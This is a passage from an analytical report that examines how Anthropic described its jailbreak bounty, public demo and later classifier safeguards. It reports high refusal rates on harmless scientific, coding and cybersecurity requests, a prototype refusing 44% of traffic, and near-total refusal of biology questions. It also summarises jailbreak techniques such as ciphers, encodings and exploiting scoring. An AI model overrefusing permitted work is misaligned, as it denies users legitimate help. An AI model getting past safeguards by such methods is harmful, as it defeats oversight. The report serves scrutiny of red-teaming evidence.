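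In an estimated 1,736 hours, no participant found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions at half detail. This is encouraging, but the test was short. At the public demo's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a test of that length would find none about 63% of the time. At the two-filter system's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would turn up none about a third of the time. For serious vulnerabilities, that many queries would turn up at most one about 12% of the time. By then, though, Cunningham and colleagues had made the test harder to withstand by giving participants sample questions with their rubrics, raising the top reward to $35,000 and paying extra for more detailed answers. The final system is probably more robust than the two-filter one, though the numbers alone don't prove it.

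Bounty participants had also failed to get the two-stage system to answer every question in full detail, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Refusals on the 2026 models

The low refusal rates did not carry over to Anthropic's most capable models, which have filters for more subjects. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% because a session can contain many requests, but Anthropic plainly expected users to notice. The system passes blocked requests to a less capable Claude model so that users get an answer instead of a refusal.

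According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis saw the model hand over about 8% of the tasks in its index, most of them science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. As with the chemical-weapons version, an average over all users is a poor guide to what a scientist will encounter.

In July Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity filters further, after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak. The new filter blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic calls the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin", and said this margin was wider for Fable 5 than for earlier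 models. It again chose a wider margin for the cybersecurity filters on the next version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic reported that these filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

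## How did Anthropic describe the results, and what did its accounts leave out?

Anthropic stated the bounty's main result in two ways. Sharma and colleagues wrote in their paper's abstract that no red teamer found a universal jailbreak that could match an unguarded model's level of detail "across most target queries". In its post of 3 February 2025, Anthropic wrote that no participant got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions "with a single jailbreak".

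The claims in the abstract and the post differ, and neither follows from the other. The abstract's claim would be false if a jailbreak drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to most of the questions. The post's claim would be false only if a jailbreak drew answers to all ten, though half that detail might be enough. Nine fully detailed answers would therefore refute the abstract but not the post, while ten half-detailed answers might refute only the post.

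Both claims hold for the reports that Anthropic counted. No report had half-detail answers to all ten questions, which supports the post. The abstract's claim depends on the full-detail scores, and the best report had full-detail answers to five questions. If "most" means more than half, that report fell one answer short, and the best participant reached six by combining reports. The margin is much wider if "most" means the "vast majority" in the paper's definition of a universal jailbreak. Neither claim covers the nine reports that had half-detail answers to seven to nine questions.

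The post's wording is also accurate only if you exclude the report that benefited from the deployment error. If that participant received answers to all ten questions, somebody got the model to produce them, even though the output filter flagged them. Sharma and colleagues explain this in a footnote, but Anthropic did not mention it in the post.

### What readers of the post could not learn

In the post's opening summary, Anthropic mentioned the prototype's "high overrefusal rates and compute overhead", and further down it conceded that such a system "might not be practical to deploy". The abstract does not hint at either problem.

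The post did not specify whether "high" meant 2% of traffic or 44%. Only the full paper gives the number, in its description of the test's methods. The post also left out the partial successes, the deployment error, the participants' exploitation of the scoring, and the $95,000 in payments, all of which the paper reports. Without the payment figure, anyone who read that Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and that nobody found one, could easily have concluded that nobody earned anything.

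The software developer Willison quoted the post on his blog and was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps" in the protection. The bounty had produced dozens of such partial jailbreaks, and Anthropic had paid for them, but the passage he quoted doesn't mention any.

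### Two systems in one abstract

The paper's abstract reports the 3,000 hours of red teaming two sentences away from the 0.38% rise in refusals and the 23.7% compute overhead. The red teaming tested the prototype, but the refusal and overhead figures are for the chemical-weapons version, which the bounty's participants never attacked.

Sharma and colleagues do distinguish the two systems. They write, accurately, that participants attacked an "early" system, that "enhanced" classifiers did well on automated tests, and that "these classifiers" have the low costs. However, "early" describes the difference poorly, because it suggests a rough first attempt that the enhanced version would surpass in every way. The early system was in fact stricter, and it owed some of its strength to refusing so much.

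The abstract ends by saying that the work "demonstrates" that defending against universal jailbreaks "while maintaining practical deployment viability is tractable". But the system that had withstood months of human attack was impractical, and the practical one had faced only automated attacks. "Tractable" is a fairly modest word, and the two results together make the conclusion plausible, but they don't demonstrate it.

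### How similar was "similar"?

Anthropic tried to bridge this gap in the February post by writing that an updated version, with the 0.38% rise in refusals, "achieved similar robustness on synthetic evaluations". Later in the same post it wrote of "a similar level of robustness" without mentioning synthetic evaluations.

Sharma and colleagues published no score for the prototype on the synthetic evaluations, so those evaluations can't support a comparison with it. They compared the chemical-weapons version with an unguarded Claude and with filters that had instructions but no special training. The paper's one direct comparison with the prototype replayed the bounty's attacks against the retrained CBRN version, which refused 1.74% of traffic. The evidence for similar robustness therefore comes from one updated system and the 0.38% figure from another.

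The researchers describe even the retrained version's results inconsistently. They credit it with "even-higher robustness" than the prototype in a figure caption, but with "the same level" in an appendix. In the main text, they warn that the results "may not be fully representative" because red teamers had not targeted this system. That warning is the most important of the three statements, and the post contains no similar one.

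In the automated test, the team apparently measured success on the same attacks it had used to set the filters' thresholds. This probably made the result look only slightly better, because there were only two thresholds to adjust. The researchers also built a subset of 5,681 attacks from techniques they had left out of the training data.

Anthropic later became more cautious. In its May 2025 safeguards report, it warned that there was "no guarantee" that its deployed filters were as robust as those attacked in earlier tests, because the deployed filters were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms. By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were advising developers that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to overfitting, which means tuning a system to its test cases until its score no longer reflects how it performs on other cases.

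### Viable in 2025, less so in 2026

According to the 2025 abstract, the enhanced classifiers "maintain deployment viability", with an absolute increase of 0.38% in production-traffic refusals and a 23.7% inference overhead. In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues cite the same two figures, giving the overhead as 23%, but write that the added refusals and overhead "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The two papers share several authors, and Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the 2025 paper, wrote most of the 2026 paper.

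The statements are less contradictory than they look. A rise of 0.38 points in refusals is an enormous improvement on a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but a 23.7% compute overhead on every conversation is hard to justify when a newer system adds only about 1%. Researchers presenting a replacement also have a reason to dwell on the faults of the earlier system. Anthropic did deploy classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though by its own account they initially covered only biological weapons and added "moderate compute overhead". The 2025 claim was therefore defensible, but it depended on a standard for "viable" that Anthropic never stated and soon raised.

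The choice of baseline also makes the later progress look larger. In its January 2026 post, Anthropic described the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. That calculation uses the 0.38-percentage-point rise over Claude's own refusals in a test of chemical-weapons filters. Measured against the 0.073% of the preceding two-filter CBRN system, the drop is about 32%. In the abstract of the accompanying paper, Cunningham and colleagues give a 40-fold saving in compute, and they state that the baseline is their exchange filter, an intermediate design that used more compute than the two-filter system. Relative to the two-filter system, the saving is about 29-fold.

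### From no universal jailbreak to one

Anthropic's January 2026 post also seems to reverse the bounty's result. Looking back on the first generation of classifiers, Anthropic wrote that it had run "a bug bounty program" in which "one universal jailbreak was found". In February 2025 it had used the same term, "bug-bounty program", for the test in which "no universal jailbreak was discovered". A reader with only these two passages will reasonably think one of them is wrong.

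The public demo best explains the count of one universal jailbreak. It offered cash prizes through HackerOne, and Anthropic judged exactly one of the resulting jailbreaks to be universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* calls the demo a red teaming challenge, and Anthropic had called it a demo, so "bug bounty" was a confusing label for it. Anthropic's other accounts fit the count less well.

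| Account | What people attacked | Universal jailbreaks reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, February 2025 | The prototype | None |
| Update to the February post, 13 February 2025 | The public demo | One, and one borderline case |
| Safeguards report, May 2025 | Several versions | "A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" |
| Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 | Two-filter system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Four that answered every question at half detail |
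| Anthropic's post, January 2026 | "The first generation" | One |

The last two rows come from accounts that Anthropic published together. The post may leave out the four attacks because they did not meet a stricter standard for detail. But Cunningham and colleagues use "universal" for attacks of the same kind when they report that the exchange filter had only "one such universal attack".

The 2026 post is in one respect a fairer summary than the 2025 abstract. It reports the 23.7% compute overhead and the 0.38-point rise in refusals beside a more closely related test, the demo in which people attacked filters against chemical weapons. Unlike the abstract, however, it leaves out the prototype and its 3,000 hours of testing.

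Anthropic also gave a different number of testers when it restated the bounty's result in the safeguards report. It described a test against "405 invited red teamers", which is the number of people invited, not the number who actively participated.

### How the press told it

Most of the coverage in February 2025 treated the two systems as one. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* introduced the CBRN prototype, gave the 4.4%, 0.38% and 23.7% figures as if the prototype had produced them, and then presented the bounty as a further test of the same system. Its reporters had evidently looked beyond the abstract, though, because they explained how participants had exploited the scoring.

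TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted both the 0.38% figure and the "impractically high refusal rates" without explaining that they described different systems, so the two seemed to contradict each other. It also reported an 81.6% reduction in successful jailbreaks, but the success rate fell by 81.6 percentage points, from 86% to 4.4%, which is a reduction of about 95%. BGR's *Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI* also presented the low overhead figures as if there were only one guarded model.

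The Decoder (2025) distinguished between the versions of the classifiers. It reported that the initial version flagged too many innocent requests and needed too much computing power, and that an improved version had addressed this in automated tests. Its later update on the demo quoted Jan Leike of Anthropic, who wrote on 9 February that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. The update was out of date by 13 February, when Anthropic announced that someone had found one.

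The fullest outside comment appeared in an MIT Technology Review article by Will Douglas Heaven, which SecurityInfoWatch republished as *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025). Heaven wrote that nobody got Claude to answer more than five of the ten questions. That is correct for a single report at full detail, but it leaves out the nine reports that got answers to seven or more questions at half detail.

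Heaven spoke to Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who had taken part in the bounty. Robey thought it "rare to see evaluations done at this scale" and said the system was at the frontier of blocking harmful queries. He also found that it often refused "basic, non-malicious questions" in subjects such as biology and chemistry. This is the most useful outside evidence about the prototype because he had used it. It supports the suspicion that an average over all traffic understated how often the prototype refused harmless scientific questions. Robey, who has developed his own jailbreak defence, favoured protecting a model with several overlapping systems.

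Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales, who also studies jailbreaks, told Heaven that users could get past the filters by writing in a cipher. Anthropic had anticipated the simplest form of this and trained the input filter to block attempts to set up a code, but ciphers and encodings were still among the most successful techniques in the demo a few days later.

In the same article, Sharma's description of the aim was more restrained than most of the headlines. "We're not saying the system is bulletproof," he told Heaven, adding that requiring enough effort would deter many attackers.

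### Who checked the results?

Anthropic chose the questions and the testers, based the scoring on its own model's answers, decided which reports to exclude, and published the outcome. HackerOne handled the reports, but its staff used Claude to grade them. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because its scaling policy would require this kind of evidence before it could widely release more dangerous models. The paper is Anthropic's own account, but it includes much that a company trying to hide weaknesses would have left out, which is a reason to trust it.

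Other organisations did attack versions of the system. Sharma and colleagues thank Haize Labs and Gray Swan, two companies that test AI models for weaknesses, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. Anthropic said in the February post that the three had tested "other prototype versions", so they did not independently check the system used in the bounty. Neither document gives their results. Haize Labs was also not fully independent of the project, because some of the paper's authors worked there.

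In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red teaming, again without reporting their results separately. They state in a footnote that outside experts, whom they don't name, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. Anthropic left this finding out of the accompanying post.

Outsiders cannot repeat the bounty without the prototype and the full list of questions. They can test other systems with the grading instructions, which Sharma and colleagues print at length. The public demo came closest to an open check because anybody could attack it, but Anthropic graded that too. Its review of the demo found that the automatic grader had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed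 the outcome for 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one question short of the end.
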